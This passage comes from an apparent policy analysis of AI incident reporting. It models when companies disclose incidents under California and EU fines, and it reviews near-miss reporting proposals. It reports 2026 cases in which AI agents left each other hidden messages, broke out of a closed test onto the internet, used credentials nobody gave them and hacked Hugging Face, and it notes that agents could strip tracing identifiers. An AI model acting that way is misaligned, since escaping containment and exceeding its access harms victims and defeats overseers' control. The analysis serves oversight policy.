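California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. With d = 2 and s = 1, an operator reports only if the probability of detection, p, is at least 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. The 2026 cases suggest that the actual probability is far lower.

| Penalty, in millions of dollars | Detection needed if d = 0.5 | If d = 2 | If d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
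| 0, as in a voluntary scheme | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, California's maximum for one violation | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 12, as in the running example | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Even these figures overstate how strongly the law deters concealment. The transparency rules that Merken and Scarcella describe apply to AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If disclosure cost a company of that size 1% of a year's revenue, or $5 million, it would have a financial reason to report only if it thought the probability of detection was at least 5/6. If the company also thought there was only an even chance that the incident met the legal definition, the expected fine after discovery would halve and the required probability would rise to about 0.91. The state could lower the required probability by treating one concealed incident as several violations.

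The EU's AI Act ties maximum fines to company size, allowing up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or €15 million if that is more. If disclosure would cost a company 1% of turnover and it expected the full 3% fine, it would report once the probability of detection reached 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, whatever its size. That is much closer to the detection rate outsiders might achieve. But the fine deters concealment only if the incident is reportable, which remained unclear in the Hugging Face case.

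Other laws don't reliably fill the gap. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. The three state laws don't apply at all to an ordinary operator like A, which doesn't develop powerful models.

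Yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that no victim had noticed. If the legal penalty were the only reason to report, they would have stayed silent. One explanation is that people judge a company more harshly when someone else exposes its incident. After the wiki story, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had refused to answer their questions about similar cases, and one promised hearings. In the model, that extra loss can be counted as part of s. With a detection probability of 0.2, the total penalty would have to be 8 to make an operator with d = 2 report. California's fine is 1, so the extra loss would have to be 7.

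A loss of that size is plausible for a famous company whose customers and employees care about safety. Anthropic may also have expected some credit for candour, which would have made disclosure less damaging. Neither consideration applies much to a little-known operator whose customers would never read about the incident. The companies that volunteered information in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how others would behave.

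### Estimating what nobody reports

Researchers can't directly count unreported agent incidents or ordinary data breaches, but they can look for their effects, as Kesari did with consumer complaints. Complaints fell after states closed the encryption loophole, which suggests that better reporting mattered, but researchers can't tell from the fall how many breaches companies had hidden.

Another approach is to compare two independent lists of breaches, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. In the earlier example, operators had already reported 30 of the 40 breaches that outsiders found. If they reported 60 breaches in all, and the same 75% rate held for all breaches, the total would be 60/0.75 = 80. The two lists together contain 70 different breaches, so about 10 would remain unknown.

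This method underestimates the total if conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems almost certain for AI agents. It also needs many more cases than 2026 has produced. AISI's test is the only incident in the table that an outsider and the operator clearly discovered independently before either made it public.

### Near misses and GovAI's proposals

The Hugging Face intrusion had warning signs. According to OpenAI, agents were leaving each other messages in a software storage system by 12 May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The people who responded to an outage on 5 July didn't grasp the outage's significance, so they fixed the immediate problem and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI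 missed or failed to act on.

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, recommends making companies report near misses like these. Reporting would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and the most serious incidents would require independent investigations. Developers would have to fix the failures they found and share the lessons. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators, rules on which data developers must preserve, and pilots of safe harbours.

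A duty to report near misses might have helped in May by forcing the team that noticed the messages to tell someone with a wider view, though an authority might not have understood the danger any sooner. The duty would also be hard to enforce. A near miss usually has no victim to notice it, so almost all of p has to come from audits and employees.

Enforcement could still work if reports of near misses stayed confidential. If reporting a near miss cost a company only 0.05 and the penalty were 1, a detection probability of about 0.05 would be enough. If the report became public and cost the company 0.5, the required probability would rise to 1/3. Confidentiality would therefore do more than larger fines to get near misses reported.

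The proposals on tracing and data would raise p more directly. An identifier attached to an agent's traffic would help Hugging Face only if the agent couldn't remove it or send its traffic by another route, and agents that have already got around other restrictions may be able to do so. Keeping records is more dependable, but OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach, and storing every run in full for years would be expensive. A rule could require complete records for agents with internet access or hacking tools and shorter summaries for the rest.

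Reporting also costs money and takes staff away from repairs. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a simple notice while they are still dealing with an incident and give the details later. For less urgent events, they propose periodic reports, which could combine incidents and leave out names. Periodic reports would suit research into common failures but wouldn't give B a timely warning, so any incident that might have reached another organization should get an immediate notice.

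They also warn that companies may avoid risk assessments if finding a problem triggers the duty to report. They propose a minimum standard for the assessments so that companies can't escape the duty by not looking. Matias and Zhang similarly think that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

A heavy penalty could instead lead operators to report too much. Suppose filing a report costs 0.01, with no other loss to the operator, and p = 0.25. If the penalty is 12, the expected penalty for concealing a reportable event is 3, so the operator will report any event it thinks has at least a 1 in 300 chance of counting as a near miss. With a penalty of 1, that threshold rises to 1 in 25. A large developer's agents might produce thousands of odd but harmless events in a month, and reporting them all could make the one that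 matters hard to find.

Narrowing the definition until it covers only disasters, as the state laws nearly do, is a bad way to avoid this. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance limits near misses to events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An authority could make that test easier to apply by listing specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or using credentials that nobody gave it. The agents in the Hugging Face case had reached the internet from a closed test more than six weeks before the intrusion.
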